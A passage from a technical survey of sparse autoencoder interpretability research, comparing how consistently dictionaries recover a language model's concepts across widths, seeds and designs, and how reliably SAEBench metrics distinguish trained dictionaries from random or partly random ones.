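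By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were new. Adding all of them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. The complete larger dictionary's error is about 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the new latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

One of the new latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on text where this latent fired than on other text, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger dictionary. The same pattern held on average for all 657 latents, so the smaller dictionary was losing information on the inputs where the new latents fired.

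Chance differences between training runs can't explain most of the 43%, because when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7. But this threshold doesn't transfer between models. For two dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, it was about 0.4.

Stitching can also overlook a concept that is missing. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the smaller dictionary's error and $g$ the new latent's contribution to the reconstruction. Adding the latent changes the mean squared error by

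$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[e \cdot g]$$

In stitching, adding a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one lowers the error only if, roughly, more than half of the latent's contribution was missing. Suppose the model represents a golden retriever as $0.8$ units along a "dog" direction and $0.6$ along a perpendicular direction for the breed. The smaller dictionary has only "dog", so its squared error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The larger dictionary has a single latent for both together. Adding that latent supplies the breed but counts "dog" twice, which raises the error to $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Stitching would therefore classify the latent as redundant, even though the smaller dictionary has nothing for the breed.

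### Splitting and combining concepts

A latent can also be new without representing a new concept, for instance because of feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example involving base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A small dictionary had one latent for base64 text, and a larger one had three, for its letters, its digits and plain text encoded in base64. The larger dictionary represents base64 in more detail, but its extra latents don't mean that the smaller one missed two unrelated subjects.

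Wider dictionaries can also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". One with nine latents can give each combination its own latent and activate only one at a time, which makes it sparser. The nine-latent dictionary contains no new information, and it has no latent for "blue" alone.

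To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

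The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of a similar width, so many latents in the wide dictionary seem to be combinations of more general ones. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein latent might also contain something specific to Einstein that the shared parts don't capture.

When a general concept seems to be missing because its latent has split into narrower ones, it may reappear if the dictionary can use more latents at once. In their work on atomic features, Peng and colleagues searched an embedding model's dictionaries for latents that detected words starting with "a". In a dictionary of 512 latents, the best one fired on 96% of words starting with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, the main "a" latent fired on only 24% of them, and a separate "ab" latent fired on 87%. A good general latent for "a" returned in the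 widest dictionaries. This drop in the general latent's coverage disappeared when the researchers let the narrower dictionaries activate as many latents per text as the widest ones.

### Changing only the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If the model's activations determined the dictionary, changing the seed would change only the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training TopK SAEs with different seeds on the same data in the same order.

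The Hungarian algorithm paired the latents of two dictionaries by finding the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. It was run once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine when each latent fires. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more dictionaries raised the share of latents with a match only slowly. Among nine dictionaries trained from different seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

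Agreement also depends on the SAE's design. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2, changing only the seed. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries had a decoder direction with a cosine of 0.7 or more to it, and unstable if at most 5% did. They then compared designs:

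| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

ReLU dictionaries were the most reproducible and had the worst reconstructions. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, and that agreement fell as width or the number of active latents increased. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues found 94% agreement between fairly narrow ReLU dictionaries. But the percentages from the three studies aren't directly comparable, because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match.

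More training reduces the disagreement but may not remove it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Consistency as a score

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) propose in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers report agreement between training runs as a standard score. Their measure, PW-MCC, applies the mean correlation coefficient from the synthetic tests to two learned dictionaries. It is the average cosine between paired latents, and it equals 1 if the dictionaries have the same directions. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80 on a language model's activations, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that high consistency is achievable. This score isn't directly comparable to the 42% and 30% figures, because an average doesn't show how agreement is distributed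 across pairs. A score of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, or that three quarters of the pairs are identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.20.

On synthetic data with 16 true features, the score rose and fell with the recovery of those features. TopK matched the true directions much better than ReLU, with average cosines of 0.97 and 0.63, although ReLU was more reproducible on real models. But in the synthetic test, the TopK SAE had as many latents as there were true features, and K was the true number active at once, and nobody knows either number for a language model.

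Different runs can also share the same mistake. They all minimise the same training loss, which favours feature absorption, so a hundred dictionaries could all have a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short".

Consistency measures something that other scores don't. In the study of training data by Ghosh and colleagues, loss recovered and many other benchmark scores changed little while the latents changed a lot. Between 5 million and 500 million tokens, one ReLU dictionary for Gemma-2-2B went from 0.703 to 0.712 on automated interpretability and from 0.657 to 0.641 on RAVEL. Its sparse probing score changed more, from 0.756 to 0.805. But in their matching test, only 28% of a ReLU dictionary's latents had a strict match after 5 million tokens, rising to 47% after 50 million.

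The looser matches often paired unrelated latents. One latent in a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens fired on medical words, especially ones about cancer, but its partner in the fully trained dictionary fired on mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues measured every match against one reference dictionary for each setting, so we can't tell how many of that dictionary's latents a second full training run would have reproduced.

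### Are the unmatched latents missing concepts?

Some unmatched latents are easy to interpret, which suggests that the other dictionary missed something. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words, often in other languages. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary might never have thought to look for the citations. But the country names may still have activated a combination of other latents in the second dictionary, such as one for countries and one for legal citations.

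Unmatched latents tend to be less readable than shared ones and matter less for reconstruction. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents barely changed explained variance, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

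Unstable latents can still matter for coverage, because explained variance is an average over ordinary text and would barely fall if a rare but dangerous concept disappeared. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries by pooling latents from several seeds, removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After a little more training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. But the latents left out could be the ones that interest a researcher looking for rare concepts.

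Unstable latents from different dictionaries may also describe the same information in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents also accounted for much of the unstable latents in other dictionaries. They used synthetic activations in 32 dimensions to show how this could happen. Eighty true features pointed in general directions, and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries found roughly the same plane.

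The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. GPT-2's unstable latents spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, and its stable latents over 80%, by the researchers' measure of effective dimension. Two dictionaries could overlap in such a large space and still miss different concepts.

Reproducible latents seem to depend on what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the agreement disappeared, though automated interpretability scores could still be high.

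### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Two complete dictionaries can disagree when a concept needs more than one direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B arranges ages, temperatures, days and colours along curves or surfaces, known as manifolds. These shapes affect what the model writes. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

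Suppose a model arranges the twelve months in a circle, 30 degrees apart. Dictionary A has latents pointing at January, May and September, and dictionary B has latents pointing at March, July and November. Each dictionary can reconstruct any month exactly by adding nonnegative multiples of the two directions nearest to it. But the closest directions in A and B are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5 and no latents match at a threshold of 0.7. The comparison would show complete disagreement, although neither dictionary has lost any information about the months.

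Stitching would handle this case correctly if researchers measured the reconstruction error directly. Dictionary A already reconstructs the months perfectly, so adding B's March latent could only increase the error. The cosine shortcut would wrongly classify that latent as new.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways to represent such a concept. A dictionary **captures** the manifold if one small group of latents reconstructs all of it. It **tiles** the manifold if different latents fire on different parts, such as one for each month. They found that real SAEs usually do some of both, with many overlapping latents, and they call this dilution. On synthetic data with four manifolds active at once, SAEs captured the manifolds best when about four latents could fire, and did worse with fewer or many more.

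When a dictionary tiles a concept, with each latent covering part of it, the latents can look like separate concepts. A dictionary with one latent for each month hasn't necessarily found twelve times as much as one that represents the whole circle of months with a small group of latents. To find such groups without labels, Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that fired together more or less often than expected. This recovered the original manifolds in synthetic data. Comparing these groups would be a fairer test of whether two dictionaries contain the same concepts, but the groups are less reliable in real models because many latents respond to several concepts at once.

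### When is a dictionary uniquely determined?

Song and colleagues use a theorem similar to the uniqueness result from Peng and colleagues described earlier. The theorem depends on the spark condition. A dictionary meets this condition at sparsity $k$ if no two different lists of latent activations, each with at most $k$ non-zero entries, produce the same activation. If two dictionaries both meet the condition and reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset exactly with $k$ latents at a time, they are identical except for the order and scale of their latents.

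Three directions in a plane are enough to break the condition. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let $c = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ lie halfway between them. Then

$$2a + b = a + \sqrt{2}\,c$$

Both sides use two latents, so the activation doesn't determine whether $b$ or $c$ should fire.

The theorem guarantees uniqueness with $k\binom{L}{k}^2$ suitably chosen examples, where $L$ is the number of latents and $k$ is the number active at once. For the synthetic test with 16 features, three active at once, this is 940,800 examples. For a dictionary with 16,384 latents and 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

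Two SAEs can have identical directions but latents that fire on different text. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well while activating different latents. In the example above, one encoder could use $a$ and $b$ while another used $a$ and $c$. PW-MCC would give the two SAEs a perfect score, even though latent $b$ fired in only one of them.

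Nelson and colleagues therefore measure whether dictionaries agree on the directions of their latents and on when those latents fire. They also show that firing is nearly unique if the combinations of latents that occur in the data don't overlap too much. Researchers can check this condition on a trained SAE, but they couldn't check every possible combination. Their modified TopK SAEs were more stable than standard ones and had lower reconstruction error.

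Real dictionaries are probably too small to contain every true feature. For such dictionaries, the result from Peng and colleagues that the most common features come first holds if K is appropriate and the features don't always occur together. In their theorem, a dictionary with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the feature's frequency, the sum covers all features less common than the $m$th, and $C$ is a constant. If frequencies fall off as $1, 1/4, 1/9$ and so on, and $C$ is 1, a dictionary of 10,000 latents is guaranteed to recover only about the 100 most common features. Simulated dictionaries recovered far more than the theorem guarantees.

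The theorem predicts that dictionaries of different widths will share their most common latents. In tests on two embedding models, about 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had counterparts in every larger dictionary, up to a width of 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents. More common latents were more likely to reappear in other dictionaries. These results are encouraging evidence that SAEs find some of the same structure, though embedding models represent whole texts and may be easier to decompose than a language model's activations for single tokens.

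### Why agreement doesn't show completeness

If dictionaries agree mainly on common concepts, their agreement is weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose a model has 100 common concepts and 900 rare ones. Every dictionary contains all the common concepts, and each rare concept has a 1% chance of appearing in any one dictionary. A typical dictionary then contains 109 concepts. Two such dictionaries share about 100, so 92% of each dictionary's concepts appear in the other, but each covers only 11% of the model's concepts. Combining ten dictionaries would raise coverage to only about 19%.

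The chance could also be zero. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, dictionaries with 12 million live latents are unlikely to have one for the town that appears once in a billion tokens, whatever the seed. Varying the width and training text is therefore a better way to search for missed concepts than varying only the seed.

PW-MCC doesn't change if both dictionaries lack the same concept. If only one lacks it, PW-MCC averaged over 16,384 latents falls by at most about 0.00006. The individual unmatched latents are more useful than the score. A researcher can read the text that activates them, measure whether adding them reduces the first dictionary's error on that text, and check that no small group of the first dictionary's latents already detects the same thing. A latent that passes these checks is good evidence that the first dictionary missed a specific concept, even one that nobody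 had thought to look for.

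## Do the benchmark scores agree, and do they separate good dictionaries from random ones?

Benchmark scores agree moderately when the dictionaries are very different, but hardly at all when the dictionaries are similar. The scores usually separate trained dictionaries from completely random ones, but partly random dictionaries can score nearly as well as trained ones. A slightly higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has captured more of a model's concepts.

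### SAEBench as a suite

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to find out whether better reconstruction at a given L0 carries over to other tasks. Its eight metrics cover four abilities:

| Ability | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered |
| Readability | Automated interpretability |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing, feature absorption |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), unlearning |

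They trained over 200 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, an L0 between 20 and 1,000, and one of seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated or P-annealing. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. In a P-annealing SAE, the sparsity penalty gradually changes during training to depend more on how many latents fire and less on how strongly they fire.

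### Where the rankings differ

Among the widest dictionaries of Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) at an L0 of 40 to 200. But at an L0 below 100, they came fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered, a measure of reconstruction, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected the design that did best on most of the other metrics.

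The ranking of other designs also depends on the metric. Gated SAEs did better than P-annealing SAEs on loss recovered but worse on absorption. ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstructions, but at an L0 above 200 they had the best accuracy when the probe could use only one latent.

Matryoshka's lead is largest on absorption and SCR, but it often disappears when L0 is above 200. Its lead on SCR also disappears on Pythia-160M.

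The lead also doesn't show that Matryoshka SAEs cover more concepts. Most of the labelled tests use general concepts, such as professions, languages and first letters, which Matryoshka training favours. Korznikov and colleagues measured how closely latents matched the true features in SynthSAEBench's artificial activations. With 20 latents active, Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest average similarity of four designs (0.31), and TopK SAEs had the highest (0.64).

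### What changes with width and sparsity

Widening a dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improves some scores and worsens others:

| Metric | Most designs | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Improves | Improves |
| Automated interpretability | Improves | Improves |
| Absorption | Worsens | Worsens slightly |
| SCR | Worsens | Generally improves |

Wider dictionaries still had lower SCR scores when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents they removed. They checked this because removing the same number from every dictionary takes a smaller share of a larger one. Twenty latents are 0.5% of a dictionary of 4,000 but only 0.03% of one of 65,000. They think feature splitting is the likely cause of the lower scores. The widest dictionaries may also have needed more training, since they trained every dictionary on the same amount of text.

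These results don't show whether coverage rises or falls with width. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, wider dictionaries had latents for rarer chemical elements and cities. SAEBench's labelled tests contain few rare concepts, so a wider dictionary could gain latents for thousands of them while its absorption and SCR scores got worse.

Sparsity also affects the metrics differently. A low L0 often improves readability, while a high L0 reduces absorption and improves reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP. Sparse probing and SCR scores are sometimes best at an intermediate L0. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They don't combine the eight metrics into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary.

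A dictionary can lack a rare concept with little effect on any of the eight metrics. The labelled tests cover only a small fraction of a model's concepts, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, and the two metrics that need no labels hardly change when a rare concept is missing.

### Scoring the same dictionary five times

Chanin audited five of SAEBench's metrics, along with sae-probes, the newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets. The audit didn't cover absorption, which detects one specific fault, or unlearning, which needs a chat model.

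Chanin scored one published dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed of the test. The dictionary stayed the same, so any variation in its score was noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation across the five runs, two dictionaries scored once each must differ by at least

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before noise in the test becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The 2.78 comes from the t-distribution, which allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs.

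| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (Disentangle) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL (Cause only) | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
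| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 20 latents removed, the standard deviation was 0.016, so the smallest reliable difference between scores is about 0.06. That is larger than the dictionary's average score of 0.045.

RAVEL's overall score varies by only 0.001 between runs, even though the two scores it averages, Cause and Isolation, each vary by almost 0.02. So when one rises, the other must fall by nearly the same amount. Each run probably learns a mask that balances the two differently.

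By this standard, the RAVEL scores of 0.573 for BatchTopK and 0.572 for JumpReLU are indistinguishable. Matryoshka's 0.560 is far enough below both that noise in the test is unlikely to explain the gap. But such a gap may still come from the random seed used to train each dictionary.

### Scores during training

Further training should usually improve a dictionary, so its quality scores should rise. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Most metrics improved, but TPP fell in all four dictionaries when the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR with 10 latents removed fell in both BatchTopK dictionaries.

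These four dictionaries differed a lot in design and sparsity, so they should have been fairly easy to tell apart. Their differences in mean squared error were about 14 times as large as the fluctuations during training. The ratio was between 5 and 7 for sae-probes but only 1.8 for automated interpretability.

Developers usually compare dictionaries that are much more alike. Chanin therefore trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, the number of nested dictionary sizes used at each training step. Each version had three training seeds. For each of 34 scores, the variation was then split into three parts:

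| Score | Between versions | Between training seeds | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL (Disentangle) | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Differences between versions accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores. Pure noise would exceed that level less than once in a thousand trials. The seven scores were mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine between activations and reconstructions, the share of latents that ever fire, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL. The first three all measure reconstruction, so the seven scores provide fewer than seven independent signals.

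This result may mean that most of the metrics are too noisy to detect real differences, or that the four versions are about equally good at what those metrics measure. Either way, if a developer trained each version once and picked the one with the best SCR score, the choice would depend mostly on the random seeds. With 10 latents removed, a different version had the best SCR score for each of the three seeds, although this would happen more than a third of the time if the winners were random.

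Some of the more reliable scores also disagreed with each other. The version with one nested size per step had better reconstruction scores on every seed, but the version with two scored better on sae-probes with five latents.

Chanin also compared how pairs of metrics ranked the dictionaries, leaving out the noisiest metrics. The average rank correlation was 0.44 for the four very different dictionaries and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Both figures are rough because four dictionaries can be ranked in only 24 ways.

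### Comparing the scores with known features

A metric can be steady and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with five designs and seven levels of sparsity, then compared the SAEs' rankings on each metric with their ranking on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well latents match true directions.

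| Test | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing of single features, k = 1 | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing of single features, k = 16 | 0.49 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best overall, but its scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish good dictionaries well. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

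The most damaging result for SCR was that a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs when the test removed 10 latents. The perfect dictionary's 4,096 latents had exactly the directions and activations of 4,096 true features. It scored poorly possibly because the test always removes a fixed number of latents. If a single latent carries the unwanted feature, removing nine others can only delete information that the classifier might need. This would also explain why better dictionaries scored worse when the test removed 500 latents.

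Chanin recommends dropping both SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong because its scores are noisy, fall during training when the test removes many latents, and don't track MCC when it removes only 10. The case against SCR is weaker when the test removes few latents. With 10 removed, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.65, and SAEBench removes 20 for its main results. But the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across three variants of the synthetic data. These figures are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs.

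If we drop SCR and TPP, Matryoshka SAEs come first on three metrics instead of five: absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. The differences on sparse probing are small.

A metric that tracks MCC may also fail to detect missing features, because the perfect dictionary gets a perfect MCC while containing only a quarter of the true features.

### Does probing accuracy fall when a feature is missing?

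The same experiment included a more direct test of whether probing detects missing features. Chanin assumed that the SAEs had learned roughly the 4,096 most common features, then probed for those and for some of the other 12,288. If probing does detect missing features, accuracy should be much lower for the second group.

Chanin reports correlations instead of average accuracies, so the results don't show how many points accuracy falls when a feature is missing. For single missing features, accuracy had little correlation with a dictionary's MCC (0.01 to 0.23). But the correlation rose to about 0.7 on variants of the data where features fired more often or varied more in strength. Chanin's explanation is that probes can detect a missing feature through related latents when that feature fires often enough.

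Accuracy might fall only slightly when a dictionary lacks a specific concept. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, and the test uses equal numbers of texts about labradors and random other texts, 10% of which mention some other dog. A probe that uses only the dog latent classifies all the labrador texts and 90% of the others correctly, for an accuracy of 95%. If the other texts were all about other dog breeds, the dog latent would fire on every text and accuracy would fall to 50%. A test for a missing specific concept therefore needs negative examples that share the more general concept.

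Chanin also tried two damaged versions of a trained dictionary with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-2B. In one, the latents fired as before but had swapped directions with each other. In the other, all the weights were random, with the threshold set to give the same L0. These tests used fewer tasks than usual, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones:

| Dictionary | Sparse probing, k = 5 | Automated interpretability | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
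|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Completely random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Replacing every learned latent with a random one lowered probing accuracy by only 11 percentage points. Losing a single latent will usually lower the average accuracy by far less.

Shuffling the directions had no effect on the probing or automated interpretability scores, because both depend only on when latents fire. A dictionary could score well on both even if all its directions were wrong. RAVEL and SCR clearly detected the damage, because they use the directions to change activations. SCR can therefore expose a broken dictionary, even though it is unreliable for ranking working ones. TPP also fell almost to zero, but it started so low that the drop is not much larger than its noise.

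### Freezing part of the dictionary

Completely random dictionaries are easy to beat. Korznikov and colleagues set a harder test by training SAEs with one part held at or near its random starting values:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the directions stay random, while the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.
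- **Frozen Encoder:** each latent responds to a fixed random combination of the activation's entries, while the firing threshold and the directions are learned.

They compared these baselines with ordinary SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens. The main tests used dictionaries of 73,728 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the headline results, a baseline scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on RAVEL.

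Those figures don't all describe the same baseline. The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder and the RAVEL score from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The full results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds, show that no baseline matched the trained SAE on everything:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
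| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The Frozen Decoder came closest to the trained SAE on probing, but its RAVEL score was only slightly above the score of about 0.5 for an edit that changes nothing. The Soft-Frozen Decoder matched the trained SAE on RAVEL but was about 13 percentage points worse at probing with five latents. A developer who reported only one of these tests could make a partly random dictionary look as good as a trained one, but that would be much harder if they reported all of them.

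The RAVEL match is also imprecise. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.049 for the trained SAE and 0.038 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. With three seeds each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.10, so either could be meaningfully better.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison with JumpReLU SAEs, another layer of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using two ways of choosing the random starting values. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-latent probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20. These metrics therefore detected training in most comparisons, though often by a small margin.

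At the other two layers, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL. The baselines scored almost the same, but this is weak evidence about random dictionaries because even the trained ones hardly worked. The result at layer 12 is more informative because both scores there are well above 0.5.

### How much a partly random dictionary can still learn

One objection is that the baselines aren't really random, because a Frozen Decoder still has an encoder that can learn to fire on French text or on words about money. Chanin's shuffled dictionary also shows that automated interpretability and probing scores don't depend on the dictionary's directions, so it isn't surprising that the baselines score well on those tests.

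The Soft-Frozen Decoder has even more freedom. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction, the latent can move as far as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$, and all three have length 1. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the direction of a given concept. If $u$ points towards that concept, the cosine becomes about 0.6, or 30 times as large. The latent then contains a substantial learned part.

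Korznikov and colleagues make the opposite point about the same constraint. They calculate that there is practically no chance that any of the 73,728 latents can reach a cosine of 0.8 with a given true feature. So the Soft-Frozen Decoder must fail almost completely by the usual standard for recovering a feature, even though it can still learn a lot about the features.

They also tightened the constraint. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, the learned part can account for at most about 10% of each direction's squared length. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but the RAVEL score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and single-latent probing from 0.659 to 0.637. Most of the score on these tests therefore doesn't depend on learning accurate directions. The encoder was free to learn throughout, so it may account for much of the score.

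Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may also get much of their performance from small adjustments to random directions. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their starting points. They don't claim to have confirmed this explanation.

The Frozen Encoder's result is harder to explain, because its latents can't learn which patterns to respond to. But each latent still responds to a random combination of a trained model's activations. With 73,728 latents, a few will match a labelled concept by chance, like the false matches on checklists. Most of the latents weren't readable: only about 30% scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability.

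Another objection is that SAEs might represent concepts with groups of latents, so tests of single latents would miss what training adds. In some settings, including BatchTopK at layer 12, the gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline was wider with five latents than with one. Korznikov and colleagues consider the five-latent gaps, roughly 3% to 8%, small, but these gaps are well above the noise Chanin measured in that test.

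Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs don't work. The results fit the narrower claim that a good score on one of these tests doesn't show that a dictionary's directions match the model's features.

### Dictionaries of untrained models

Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the dictionary. An untrained model has learned no concepts, so a score that measures learned concepts should be low for its dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they made several versions:

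- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output
- a control in which every token gets a new random vector each time it appears, so the model can't recognise words at all.

They sampled 100 latents per dictionary and scored them mainly with fuzzing, the test that uses marked tokens. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In smaller models such as Pythia-70M, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Detection scores showed a similar pattern, so these results don't depend only on fuzzing, which was unreliable in the stability tests described earlier.

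Explained variance didn't clearly separate the models either. Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison, because a randomised model predicts text badly with or without the dictionary.

The likely reason is that text itself has a simple, sparse structure. Any one word is absent from most positions, and even a random network turns the same word into a similar activation each time. An SAE can then learn a latent for "bank" that is easy to describe, and the description predicts exactly where the latent will fire. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks either preserve this structure or add to it, but they do not settle on an explanation.

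To measure the difference, they calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p(v)$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log_2 p(v)$$

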